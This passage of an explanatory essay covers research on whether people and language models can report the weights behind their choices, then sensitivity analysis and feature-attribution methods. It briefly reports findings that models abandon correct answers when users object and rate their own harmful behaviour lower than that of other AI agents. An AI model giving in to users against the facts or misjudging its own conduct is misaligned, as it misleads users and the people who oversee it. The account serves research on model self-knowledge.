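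These results surprised specialists. Morris and colleagues described the home studies to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the outcome. On average, they predicted a correlation of 0.44 for the weights. Only three predicted 0.80, and none predicted higher. Senior faculty were the furthest off, with an average prediction of 0.32.

The other two studies applied a stricter version of Nisbett and Wilson's standard. Each observer watched all the choices of one earlier participant (the chooser), then reported that person's weights and method, with a bonus for accuracy. The observers' average correlation with the fitted weights was 0.17 lower than the choosers' own for homes and 0.25 lower for films, even though the choosers had no such bonus. The choosers' reports explained about twice as much of the variation in the fitted weights as the observers' reports did for homes, and five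 times as much for films.

The choosers evidently had information that the observers lacked, but they may have got it from memories of past choices or theories about their own tastes rather than by introspection. Morris and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and neither were observers who were demographically similar to their chooser. More simply, some people may have decided on a rule at the start, such as always taking the larger home, and later remembered it.

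Accuracy varied from nearly perfect to worse than chance. None of the measured traits, including how insightful people considered themselves, explained the variation.

### Right weights, wrong method

People knew their weights much better than their method. Fewer than half of the participants (35% to 47%) named the whole method correctly, though this was well above the one in six expected from guessing. (The decision scientists had predicted 36% for the home studies, which was almost exactly right.) Percentages are hard to compare with correlations, but Morris and colleagues also calculated standardised regression coefficients for both kinds of report, where a larger number means a closer relationship. The coefficients were 0.65, 0.74 and 0.52 for weights, but only 0.22, 0.25 and 0.27 for the use of shortcuts.

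The same weights can lead to opposite choices, depending on how a person combines them. Suppose a tenant gives size a weight of 0.5 and gives kitchen quality and quiet 0.3 each. On scales from 0 to 1, home A leads by 0.8 on size, while home B leads by 0.2 on both kitchen quality and quiet. If the tenant multiplies each lead by its weight, A gets 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 and B gets 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.12, so the tenant chooses A. If the tenant considers only which home is better on each attribute, A gets 0.5 and B gets 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6, so the tenant chooses B. A tenant who reported all three weights correctly but was wrong about which method they used would predict the wrong choice.

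The experiment's design also made accurate reports easier than they would be in ordinary life. A table named every attribute, and participants had to wait seven seconds before each choice. Choosing this way is closer to deliberation than to a nurse's sense that an infant is ill, so the results provide little evidence about whether people know the weights behind their snap judgements. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that people may be less aware of how attributes influence them when no table lists those attributes.

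Chen and colleagues studied judgements of this less structured kind in a public dataset. Its 1,396 participants first rated how important seven qualities were in an AI system's answers, such as being factual, creative or safe, and then scored 29,347 answers from 21 language models. People who rated a quality as more important favoured models that other participants saw as strong on it, but did not favour answers that scored higher on a measure of that quality calculated from the text. Length, formatting and other features not covered by the survey were related to people's scores at least as strongly as those calculated measures were.

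A person can therefore be right that they value informative answers without realising that longer answers seem more informative to them. This could also reconcile Nisbett and Wilson's findings with those of Morris and colleagues. People may know roughly how much they value the attributes they think of as reasons, yet miss influences they would never count as reasons, such as where a pair of stockings lies on a table.

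### Training known weights into a language model

With people, researchers can only estimate the weights, but they can train weights of their own choosing into a language model. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, did this with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two OpenAI models from 2024. They invented 100 decision-makers, such as Macbeth shopping for a flat, and gave each one five random weights between −100 and 100 for attributes such as floor area and ceiling height. (These are weights on attributes, not the connection strengths inside the network.) Each decision-maker preferred whichever option had the higher total

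ω₁o₁ + ω₂o₂ + … + ω₅o₅,

where each ω is a weight and each o is the option's value on that attribute, put on a common scale.

The researchers fine-tuned the models, or trained them further, on 50 example choices by each decision-maker. The examples never mentioned the weights. The models then made new choices on each decision-maker's behalf, and the researchers used regression to estimate the weights behind these choices. The estimated weights correlated 0.84 with the intended weights for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini.

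In separate sessions, where the models could not see their earlier choices, the researchers asked each model how heavily it was weighting the five attributes. GPT-4o's answers correlated 0.54 with the weights it actually used, and GPT-4o-mini's correlated 0.50. The models could not have guessed these weights from common sense, because Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. The researchers also asked the original models, which had not had the extra training, the same questions. Their answers correlated only 0.10 and −0.01 with the trained models' weights.

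Plunkett and colleagues next trained the models to give correct reports for half of the decision-makers and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The paper compares these figures with the 0.80 that Morris and colleagues found in people, but the human figure is an average of correlations calculated for each person across nine attributes, while each of the models' figures is a single correlation across 500 attributes pooled from all 100 decision-makers.

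The training also improved reports about 100 decision-makers whose preferences the researchers had not trained into the models. The correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 in GPT-4o-mini. This is useful evidence of generalisation, but weaker evidence of self-knowledge. The models could have used common sense about which flat a character would prefer to make both the choice and the report, and the training might have helped them express that common sense in numbers. Plunkett and colleagues did not test whether the benefit extends beyond choices between options with several attributes.

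### Later models

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) repeated the experiment with Qwen3 models, which have downloadable weights and range from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. Every size learned to make the right choices, but in the comparison across sizes only the largest showed signs of learning to report its new weights. Two of the mid-sized models gave reports that correlated negatively with their behaviour, and the researchers could not explain why. Of two newer Gemma-4 models, only the larger gave accurate reports.

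A better-tuned version of the largest Qwen3 model learned to choose according to the intended weights long before it could accurately report the weights it was using. At training step 1,000, the weights fitted to its choices correlated 0.82 with the intended weights, but its reported weights correlated only about 0.25 with the fitted ones. By step 3,000, the correlation between fitted and intended weights had risen to 0.92, and the correlation between reported and fitted weights had risen to 0.83, even though the training contained no examples of reports.

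Other work on recent models is less encouraging about self-knowledge in general. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested several models, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on nine evaluations of behaviour. One evaluation measured how often a model abandons correct answers on different subjects when a user objects. When the models predicted their own rates from a description of the situation, their predictions had an average correlation of 0.04 with the measured rates. The correlation rose to 0.24 when the models could see the exact test questions, but it was 0.28 when they were asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead of themselves. A model's measured rates correlated more strongly, at 0.35, with other models' predictions about themselves.

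These models showed no self-awareness by Nisbett and Wilson's standard, because general knowledge of AI systems predicted their behaviour at least as well as their own reports did. The most capable models were not detectably better at predicting their own behaviour. The models also estimated lower rates of harmful behaviour for themselves than for AI agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar found that training a model on records of its own behaviour could make its self-reports slightly more accurate, but the training also changed the behaviour, so the reports partly described how the model behaved before.

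This is compatible with the results of Plunkett and colleagues. A model might correctly report five numbers that shape every choice in a simple task, yet fail to predict how often it will give in to a user, because that depends on far more than a few fixed preferences. There is also some evidence that models have an advantage in explaining their own workings. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) examined whether models can learn to describe their internal mechanisms and, according to Atkinson and colleagues, found that a model needs less training data to explain itself than to explain another model.

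### Introspection or a stored description?

An accurate report about oneself doesn't have to come from introspection. People can know their blood group from a card in their wallet, for example. Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether something similar happened in their experiment, where training a model to choose by certain weights may also have given it a tendency to state them. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be consistent with themselves, uses the more neutral term "self-descriptions" for reports of this kind.

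Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, set two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. The report must depend on internal states in a way that nobody could infer from the input alone, and the system must represent something about those states, not just use them. For example, a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative uses its internal states, but nobody would say it is introspecting. Singh and colleagues say the Plunkett experiment controls strongly for inference from the input, but they argue that accuracy alone can't establish the second condition, because a simple rule could trigger a correct report without any self-monitoring.

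*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) is more optimistic. It cites an experiment in which researchers made a model prefer risky options by adding a fixed pattern, called a steering vector, to its internal activity. The model could still describe itself as risk-seeking, which the paper interprets as a sign that such self-knowledge is at least partly introspective. A single added pattern leaves little room for a separately stored description. But if the pattern represents risk, it could make the model both choose risky options and talk about risk without the model representing anything about its own state.

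Atkinson and colleagues looked for a shared cause of this kind inside the Qwen3 models. They compared 32 pairs of models. Both models in a pair were trained on the same decision-maker and chose well, but only one gave accurate reports. For each model, the researchers scored each newly trained part by how much it contributed to the choices, and again by how much it contributed to the reports. They then compared the two sets of scores on a scale where 1 means the same pattern and 0 means no resemblance. The average similarity was 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones.

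Such scores only approximate the effect of an intervention, so the researchers also intervened directly. They switched on only the parts of the new training that scored highest for one task, then tested the model on the other task. Recovering the same share of the full effect took 8 to 12 times as many parts in the inaccurate models as in the accurate ones. This is good evidence that accurate reports and choices tend to draw on the same stored preferences. It meets a weaker standard than the one Singh and colleagues set, because a shared cause does not show that the model represents its own states.

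The similarity scores of the two groups overlapped, so the test can't show whether a particular model's report has the right cause. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that an accurate model with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", which gives the right answer through an unrelated mechanism. Nisbett and Wilson thought the same of people who report their reasons correctly.

The question limits how informative a report can be, even when the report has the right cause. In the experiments with language models, the intended preferences were weighted sums, and the models had to answer with one number per attribute. If a person or a model followed the rule of the three-dial machine, where the effect of b depends on c, no single number for b would be correct.

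## How is an input's influence measured over a system's whole range?

On the three-dial machine, y = a + b · c, turning b can raise the display, lower it or leave it unchanged, so a single number for b's influence has to summarise many different effects. Sensitivity analysts therefore look for summaries that suit a particular purpose. Their measures differ in how much of the system's range they cover and in how they treat interactions.

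### Slopes and single changes

The simplest measure is the partial derivative, the slope of the output as one input changes and the others stay fixed. On the dial machine, the slope for a is always 1, the slope for b equals the current setting of c, and the slope for c equals the current setting of b.

A slope depends on the units of measurement. If a house's price rises by £3,000 for each extra square metre, it rises by about £279 for each extra square foot. Comparing the slope for floor area with the slope for the building's age is therefore meaningless until both are on a common scale. Analysts often multiply each slope by the standard deviation of its input and divide by the standard deviation of the output, which cancels the units. For a linear function of independent inputs, the square of each rescaled slope is the share of the output's variance that comes from that input, and the shares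 add up to 1. But the rescaled slope depends on how widely the input varies, which is not a property of the function.

Even a rescaled slope is a local measure, valid for the whole range only if the function is linear (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2019, *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false*).

Many modellers go a little further and move each input in turn from its lowest to its highest value while keeping all the others at their usual settings. Any change in the output must then come from the input they moved, but the method explores very little of the range. If three inputs are drawn as the three dimensions of a cube, with the usual settings at the centre, moving one input at a time reaches the middle of each face but never a corner. All the points lie within the largest sphere that fits inside the cube, and that sphere fills about half of the cube. With ten inputs,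 the equivalent sphere fills only 0.25% of the space. Saltelli and Paola Annoni first published this geometric argument in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*.

The figure measures how much of the space the method never visits, not how much it gets wrong. If the inputs don't interact, an analyst who sweeps each one across its range learns everything about the function, even if it curves. The unexplored space matters because it may contain interactions, which the analyst can't detect by moving one input at a time from a single starting point. That is why the careful student who began with every dial at 0 concluded that b and c did nothing.

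### Starting again from somewhere else

One remedy is for the student to repeat the procedure from other starting points. The statistician Max Morris proposed a systematic way to do this in 1991, in *Factorial Sampling Plans for Preliminary Computational Experiments*. The analyst picks a starting point at random, runs the model, moves one input by a step Δ and runs it again. The change in the output divided by the step is called an elementary effect:

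EEᵢ = [f(x₁, …, xᵢ + Δ, …, x_d) − f(x₁, …, x_d)] / Δ.

The analyst then moves the next input from the new point, and so on until every input has moved once. This takes d + 1 runs for d inputs. *The Morris screening method*, a guide from the French research agency CEA, gives 5 to 10 repetitions of this sequence as the usual number. The 21 inputs in Imam and colleagues' building study would therefore need 110 to 220 simulations.

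The analyst then calculates the mean of each input's effects, the mean of their absolute values (ignoring the signs) and their standard deviation. For dial a, every effect is 1, so both means are 1 and the standard deviation is 0. For dial b, the effect equals the value of c. Over all settings of c, this effect has a mean of 0, a mean absolute value of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.58. The rises and falls cancel in the plain mean, as before, but not in the other two figures.

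A large standard deviation shows that an input's effect varies, but not why. The effects of b would vary even if the function were y = b², which has no other input to interact with. The scores also still depend on the inputs' units, so Pujol and Weber, in the documentation for their program *morris*, strongly recommend rescaling inputs of different magnitudes before comparing their scores.

### Splitting the variance

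Morris's method needs relatively few model runs, and analysts mostly use it to screen out unimportant inputs before an analysis that needs more. The best-known measures for that second stage come from the Russian mathematician Ilya Sobol, who published them in English in 1993. Suppose we run a model many times, drawing each input at random and independently of the others. The output will have some variance V, which Sobol's method splits among the inputs and their combinations.

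Start with the average output, f₀. Learning the value of one input shifts the output we should expect by

fᵢ(xᵢ) = E[y | xᵢ] − f₀,

where E[y | xᵢ] is the average output when xᵢ has that value. Learning two inputs may shift it by more than the sum of their separate shifts, and the extra part is

fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) = E[y | xᵢ, xⱼ] − fᵢ − fⱼ − f₀.

Continuing with groups of three and more eventually rebuilds the whole function as a sum of such pieces. Each piece averages to zero over any one of its own inputs. If we take two different pieces, at least one of them contains an input that the other lacks, and averaging their product over that input gives zero because the inputs are independent. The pieces are therefore uncorrelated, and their variances simply add up:

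V = ΣVᵢ + ΣVᵢⱼ + … .

Two indices follow from this. The first-order index counts only what an input does alone, and the total index adds every interaction in which it takes part:

Sᵢ = Vᵢ / V = Var(E[y | xᵢ]) / V

Tᵢ = (all the parts that involve xᵢ) / V = E[Var(y | all inputs except xᵢ)] / V.

The first-order index is the fraction by which we should expect the output's variance to fall if we learned the true value of xᵢ. The total index is the fraction of the variance we should expect to remain if we learned the true value of every input except xᵢ. According to Saltelli and colleagues, Karl Pearson proposed the first-order index in 1905 to measure curved relationships between two variables.

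If each dial on the dial machine takes any value from −1 to 1 with equal probability, each has an average of 0 and a variance of 1/3. The only pieces are a, with a variance of 1/3, and b · c, with a variance of 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, so V is 4/9. The first-order indices are 3/4 for a and 0 for both b and c. The total indices are 3/4 for a and 1/4 each for b and c. These add up to 5/4 because the interaction between b and c is counted in both of their total indices.

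Input b can score zero and still matter because it controls how much c affects the display. If we learn that b is 0, the variance of the display falls from 0.44 to 0.33 because c no longer has any effect, and if we learn that b is 1, the variance rises to 0.67 because c has its full effect. Averaged over all settings of b, the variance is unchanged at 0.44. Learning b alone therefore removes none of the variance on average, but learning b and c together removes a quarter of it.

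Analysts estimate these averages from pairs of runs when a simulation is too large to work them out by hand. If two runs share the same value of b and have fresh random values for everything else, the covariance between their outputs equals V_b. If two runs share everything except b, half the average squared difference between their outputs equals the part of the variance that involves b. Accurate estimates can take thousands of runs.

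An alternative that needs less computation is to average the squared slope over the whole range. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) notes that, for sufficiently smooth functions, this gives an upper bound on the total index. For dial b, the average squared slope is 1/3 and the bound is 0.30, a little above the true total of 0.25.

### When inputs move together

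The variances add up only if the inputs are independent. Take y = x₁ + x₂, where both inputs follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.5. Each first-order index is then 0.75, so the two sum to 150% of the variance, while each total index is only 0.25. The total index is smaller because learning x₁ also tells us something about x₂, and the first-order index includes that shared information while the total index leaves it out.

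Sometimes the inputs can't vary separately. Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, give the example of two inputs whose only possible values are (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0). When the first input is 1, the second must be 0. Machine-learning models often have a milder version of this problem. Scholbeck and colleagues point out that such a model was trained on little or no data for many combinations of its inputs, so its outputs for those combinations don't reflect anything real. A bank's program will produce a score for a 20-year-old with 30 years in the same job, but if an analysis includes this applicant, part of its result is meaningless.

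Art Owen suggested dividing the variance among the inputs using a rule that the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing a team's earnings among its members. Machine learning also uses this rule to divide credit for single predictions. We add the inputs one at a time, measure how much more of the variance each one explains, and average each input's results over every possible order. These averages, as fractions of the total variance, are called Shapley effects. They can't be negative, and they add up to 1.

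Consider again the judge who follows the rule 3X + Y, where the cues have a correlation of 0.5 and the judgements have a variance of 13. If both cues are normally distributed, X alone explains 12.25 of the variance and Y alone explains 6.25. X therefore contributes 12.25 when it comes first and 13 − 6.25 = 6.75 when it comes second, for an average of 9.5. Y contributes 6.25 when it comes first and 0.75 when it comes second, for an average of 3.5. Dividing these averages by 13 gives Shapley effects of 0.73 for X and 0.27 for Y, whereas Hoffman's formula gave 0.81 and 0.19. Both sets of weights add up to 1 and describe the same judge, but they differ because the two formulas divide the overlap between the cues differently.

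With independent inputs, the rule divides each interaction equally among the inputs involved. On the dial machine, b adds nothing if it is added before c and 1/4 if it is added after, so its Shapley effect is 1/8. The three effects are 3/4, 1/8 and 1/8.

Iooss and Prieur (2017), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, studied this same function with normally distributed inputs and a correlation between a and c. If all three inputs have a variance of 1 and the correlation is zero, their formulas give Shapley effects of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25. With a correlation of 0.7, the effects become 0.42, 0.29 and 0.29. The share for b rises, although b is not correlated with either of the other inputs, because a now provides information about c, so knowing b is useful even before we learn c. An analyst could not work out this explanation from the three shares alone. *High-dimensional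 reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) lists as a limitation that Shapley effects can't separate interactions from dependence between the inputs.

Shapley effects can also give credit to an input that the function doesn't use. If y = x₁, and x₂ has a correlation of ρ with x₁, Iooss and Prieur find that x₂ receives a share of ρ²/2, which is about 40% at a correlation of 0.9. Herin, Il Idrissi and colleagues (2022), in *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis*, report that this is known as "Shapley's joke". They propose a different way of averaging over the orders, which gives such an input zero.

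Whether it is a fault to give weight to an input that has no effect on the output depends on what the weight is for. Owen and Prieur find it reasonable that two inputs get equal shares when each determines the other exactly, since either one is enough to predict the output. Equal shares are right for someone deciding what to measure, but they would badly mislead a mechanic deciding which part to adjust, because adjusting x₂ would do nothing.

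### Choosing an index for the job

Sensitivity analysts try to decide on their purpose before they choose a sensitivity measure. Suppose they can measure only one uncertain input more accurately. If the inputs are independent, they should compare first-order indices, which show the expected reduction in the output's variance from measuring each input. On the dial machine, they should measure a. They should be more careful if they can measure two or more inputs, because b and c are worth measuring only as a pair.

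Someone who wants to simplify a model needs to know which inputs they can fix at a convenient value. They should use the total index, because an input with a total index of zero has no effect either alone or in combination with other inputs. Someone who used first-order indices instead would wrongly fix b, and the variance of the display would then be between 0.33 and 0.67, depending on the value chosen.

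Shapley effects are less precise for both jobs. Iooss and Prieur argue that an input with an effect close to zero can be fixed, but that a larger effect mixes what the input does alone with what it does in combination with others. For example, dial b has a Shapley effect of 1/8, but learning b first leaves the variance unchanged on average, and learning it last reduces the variance by a quarter of the original total.

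Analysts also use these methods to look for errors. If the output depends strongly on an input that everyone thought irrelevant, either the system has a surprising feature or the code has a mistake. Changing many inputs at once also runs the model on unfamiliar combinations of inputs, where it is more likely to crash. Saltelli and colleagues count this as an advantage because crashes can expose bugs. To find out what causes a particular kind of result, such as a flood, analysts can run the model many times with random inputs, separate the runs that produced a flood from the rest, and compare the inputs in the two groups.

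None of the variance-based indices shows whether increasing an input raises or lowers the output. For example, each input has the same first-order, total and Shapley scores in the machines y = a + b · c, y = −a + b · c and y = a − b · c. Someone who had memorised only those scores would not know whether to turn dial a up or down to raise the display.

### The same machine with a different range

All these scores also depend on how widely we let the inputs vary. In the table below, only the range of c changes. The machine is the same, and a and b still vary between −1 and 1.

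| Range of c | First-order indices (a, b, c) | Total indices (a, b, c) | Shapley effects (a, b, c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 3/4, 0, 0 | 3/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 3/4, 1/8, 1/8 |
| −3 to 3 | 1/4, 0, 0 | 1/4, 3/4, 3/4 | 1/4, 3/8, 3/8 |
| 0 to 2 | 3/7, 3/7, 0 | 3/7, 4/7, 1/7 | 3/7, 1/2, 1/14 |

Widening the range of c makes a drop from 3/4 to 1/4 on every index, although a has the same range and the same effect on the display as before. In the last row, c varies exactly as much as in the first, but around 1 instead of 0. This is enough to make b as important as a by the first-order index and more important by the other two. A weight of this kind therefore belongs to the system together with an assumed spread of inputs. (The biologist Richard Lewontin made a similar objection to dividing the causes of a trait between genes and environment.)

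In practice, the choice of range may matter more than the choice of index. *Global sensitivity analysis workflows and rankings* (2025) compared various methods on three simulators of differing complexity. The methods mostly ranked the inputs in a similar order, but they all required the analyst to specify the ranges, a step the study calls "particularly critical".

This complicates any test of people's intuitions. A building modeller who is asked how much the U-value of a wall matters has to imagine some range of walls, and the modeller's ranking is only comparable with a calculated one if both assume the same range. If the modellers in Imam and colleagues' study pictured different ranges from those in the simulations, some of their apparent errors may have been disagreements about the range. That seems unlikely to explain why a quarter of them appeared to do worse than chance.

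The range chosen for an input can also be badly wrong. The safety model for the proposed nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada assumed that water would take a long time to seep down from the surface. New evidence suggested that the parameter behind this assumption might need to be ten thousand times higher. A sensitivity analysis confined to a narrow range around the original value would have missed the danger, whichever index it used.

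People may have an incentive to choose input ranges that suit them. Saltelli and colleagues observe that companies facing regulation tend to exaggerate uncertainty, while regulators tend to play it down. They recommend sensitivity auditing, which extends the analysis to the whole process behind a model, including its purpose, its assumptions, and whether anyone has inflated or deflated the uncertainty of its inputs to get the result they wanted. European Commission guidelines recommend a seven-point checklist for this.

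### What analysts do in practice

Saltelli and colleagues reviewed 280 highly cited papers on sensitivity or uncertainty analysis, published between 2012 and 2017 in 19 subject areas. They found that 34% changed one input at a time, 41% used a global method, and 25% either had no sensitivity analysis or didn't make the method clear. Changing one input at a time is safe when the model is linear, but only 7% of the papers had a clearly linear model. The share using a global method ranged from about 10% in pharmacology and toxicology to more than 70% in immunology and microbiology.

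Estimates of the problem vary a lot with the counting method. According to the review's abstract, 42% of the papers fail to explore the inputs properly, while UABDivulga's *Most published sensitivity analyses are wrong* (2016), a university news article, reported an earlier figure from Saltelli of 96%. The more cautious numbers are still bad, particularly since other researchers copy highly cited papers. Tarantola, Ferretti and colleagues (2024) conclude in *An annotated timeline of sensitivity analysis* that local methods still dominate in practically all disciplines.

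*Global Sensitivity Analysis. The Primer* (Saltelli, Ratto and colleagues, 2008) suggests that part of the reason may be training, since researchers have learned more calculus than random sampling and so think in terms of slopes. Global methods can also produce results that whoever commissioned the analysis may not want to hear. For example, an honest analysis of a road scheme might show that it could make a large profit or a large loss.

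### The same measures in machine learning

Scholbeck and colleagues include Sobol's way of splitting a function into pieces among the methods that machine learning researchers reinvented. The approach goes back to a 1948 paper by Wassily Hoeffding.

Another example is permutation importance, a popular way to score a trained model's inputs. The analyst shuffles one input's values across cases, so that each loan applicant gets somebody else's income, and measures how much less accurate the model becomes. The runs before and after shuffling form pairs that differ only in that input, the same kind of pairs that analysts use to estimate a total index. If the model is perfectly accurate before shuffling and its inputs are independent, the average squared error after shuffling equals 2 · Tᵢ · V. For dial b, this error would be 2 × 1/4 × 4/9 = 2/9.

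Recent work combines the two fields more deliberately. Calculating Shapley effects exactly normally requires considering every possible group of inputs, and the 21 inputs in Imam and colleagues' building form more than two million groups. *Exact Shapley Attributions in Quadratic-time for FANOVA Gaussian Processes* (2025) avoids this for a type of machine-learning model built from Sobol-style pieces, so that calculation time grows only with the square of the number of inputs. For other systems, analysts can train a fast approximate model on a few runs of the slow one and analyse that, although the scores are only as accurate as the approximation. When Iooss and Prieur tried this on a standard test function with three inputs, 200 runs gave satisfactory Shapley effects, but the estimates deteriorated quickly with fewer runs.

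Razavi, Panigrahi and Abbasnezhad (2026), in a conference tribute to Sobol, present X-VARS, which measures sensitivity to changes of different sizes. They report that it is much faster than SHAP, a widely used Shapley-based tool for explaining machine-learning models, and gives more information about curvature and interactions.

Scholbeck and colleagues argue that in machine learning, the method often determines what "importance" means, so scores from different methods often can't be compared. They think machine learning researchers could still learn from sensitivity analysts, who first define a task, such as finding which inputs can be held constant, and then choose an index that suits it.

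## How is credit for a single output divided among its inputs?

Someone refused a loan wants to know which inputs counted in their own case. Local attribution methods address this question, while Sobol indices and Shapley effects describe a system over a whole range of cases. Suppose all three dials on the machine y = a + b · c are set to 1, so the display reads 2. The problem is how much of that 2 to credit to each dial.

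### From slopes to shares

The cheapest method is to take the gradient, the list of slopes ∂f/∂xᵢ at the case in question. With every dial at 1, all three slopes are 1. Many engineers multiply each slope by the input's own value,

xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ,

which for a linear function gives the amount that each input supplies, like the dollar amounts in the example of the two investments. The dials are all at 1, so this method, called gradient times input, also gives 1, 1 and 1.

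Occlusion means replacing one input with a neutral value and recording how far the output falls:

f(x) − f(x with xᵢ replaced).

If the neutral value is 0, resetting any one dial lowers the display from 2 to 1, so the scores are again 1, 1 and 1. They add up to 3 rather than 2 because resetting either b or c removes the whole product.

LIME, which Marco Ribeiro and two colleagues introduced in 2016, resembles policy capturing on a small scale. The analyst makes many variants of the case by switching some inputs off, runs the model on each, and fits a weighted sum to the outputs. Variants closer to the original case count for more. In the notation of Sarpong and Commey, LIME picks the formula g that minimises

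Σ π(z) · [f(x_z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g),

where z lists which inputs are switched on, x_z is the matching variant, π(z) is its closeness to the original, and Ω is a penalty on complicated formulas. Without the penalty, and with a variant's weight halved for every dial switched off, the fitted coefficients on the dial machine are 1, 2/3 and 2/3. If all eight variants count equally, they are 1, 1/2 and 1/2. As the original case and its nearest variants come to dominate, they approach 1, 1 and 1.

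A slope can also miss an input altogether. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so the gradient gives no credit to the only input there is. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, averages the slope along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the actual case and multiplies the result by the distance the input has moved:

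IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt.

On the dial machine, this means turning all three dials up together from 0 to 1. The slope for a is 1 throughout. The slope for b equals the setting of c, which climbs steadily from 0 to 1 and so averages 1/2. Likewise, the slope for c equals the setting of b and averages 1/2. The scores are therefore 1, 1/2 and 1/2, which add up to 2.

The last method again uses Shapley's rule, here to divide the change in one output as the inputs switch, one at a time, from their baseline values to their actual ones. Switching b on adds 0 if c is still off and 1 if c is already on, so b gets the average, 1/2, as does c. SHAP is based on this idea. One version, KernelSHAP, chooses the weights π(z) in a LIME-style fit so that the coefficients equal the Shapley values.

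One reason to prefer Integrated Gradients is that it needs less computation. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs, so changing them one at a time in just one order takes about 10,000 runs of the network. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 gradient calculations were usually enough for their method.

### Why completeness and linearity?

Sundararajan and colleagues could not find an experiment that would settle which attribution method was best. One popular test deletes the highest-scoring pixels and checks whether the network's confidence drops, but confidence might drop just because the network has never seen an image altered in this way. They instead wrote down axioms, or properties that any good method should have.

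Completeness requires the scores to add up to f(x) − f(x′), the difference between the output and its baseline value. This matters most when people use the output as a number, such as an insurance premium. Gradient and occlusion both fail this test on the dial machine.

Linearity requires that if one model is a weighted sum of two others, each input's score is the same weighted sum of its scores in those two models. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) gives the practical example of models that average the predictions of many decision trees, where we would expect an input's credit to be the average of its credits in the individual trees.

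Two other axioms are that an input the function doesn't use gets zero, and that two models with identical outputs get identical scores, even if they compute those outputs differently. The second rules out some popular shortcuts, such as dividing the credit layer by layer. For the product x₁ · x₂ · x₃, with every input at 1 and a baseline of zeros, this shortcut gives 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 if the network multiplies the first two inputs before multiplying by the third. If the network multiplies the last two first, it gives 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Applying Shapley's rule to the whole function gives each input 1/3 in both cases.

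This axiom limits what we can learn from attributions about how a system works. Hoffman's two judges use different formulas but always reach the same verdict, so they must receive the same attributions.

*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) points out that a set of axioms can be strict enough to leave only one method. The four axioms above aren't strict enough, since Integrated Gradients and Shapley values both satisfy them, and both also treat interchangeable inputs equally. The two methods agree on the dial machine, but not if we change it to y = a + b · c². Integrated Gradients then gives b 1/3 and c 2/3, because with all the dials at t on the way up, the slopes for b and c are t² and 2t², which average 1/3 and 2/3. Shapley values still give b and c 1/2 each, because c² equals c at 0 and 1 and, as *Model free variable importance for high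 dimensional data* (2022) explains, Shapley values depend only on the function's values when each input is either fully off or fully on.

| Scores for a, b and c, with all dials at 1 and a baseline of 0 | y = a + b · c | y = a + b · c² |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, or gradient times input | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 2 |
| Occlusion | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| LIME (weight halved per dial switched off) | 1, 2/3, 2/3 | 1, 2/3, 2/3 |
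| Integrated Gradients | 1, 1/2, 1/2 | 1, 1/3, 2/3 |
| Shapley values | 1, 1/2, 1/2 | 1, 1/2, 1/2 |

Sundararajan and Najmi identified the further axioms that separate Integrated Gradients from Shapley values. The first, proportionality, applies when the output depends only on the sum of the inputs and the baseline is zero. It requires each input's credit to be proportional to its size. For example, (x₁ + x₂)³ equals 216 when the inputs are 5 and 1. Integrated Gradients divides this into 180 and 36, a ratio of five to one, while Shapley's rule divides it into 170 and 46. The second axiom requires that when a function never falls as an input rises, raising that input never reduces its credit. If the common list of axioms is combined with a requirement that units of measurement make no difference, adding the first axiom singles out Integrated Gradients, and adding the second instead singles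 out Shapley values. Both axioms sound reasonable, so the uniqueness proofs mostly replace a choice between methods with a choice between axioms.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, argue that the usual axioms are too restrictive. They prove that completeness, linearity and zero credit for unused inputs together force any method to give

slope × (distance from the baseline) + a remainder,

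and that, for methods that respond smoothly to changes in the model, the remainder is small if the function is nearly straight. On such functions, all the approved methods are close to gradient times input.

One approach keeps only the linearity requirement. It first scores the simplest functions, which equal 1 inside a box and 0 outside it, and then treats any continuous function as a sum of these box functions. Under one natural way of scoring the boxes, an input's score is the average output when that input keeps its actual value and the others range freely. Sobol's first-order index uses the same average. For our dials, which range from −1 to 1, the scores are 1, 0 and 0. These don't add up to 2, and even an unused input gets the function's average output instead of zero. Other ways of scoring the boxes reproduce existing methods, so someone still has to choose one, but the framework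 makes that starting assumption easier to see.

### Credit for pairs

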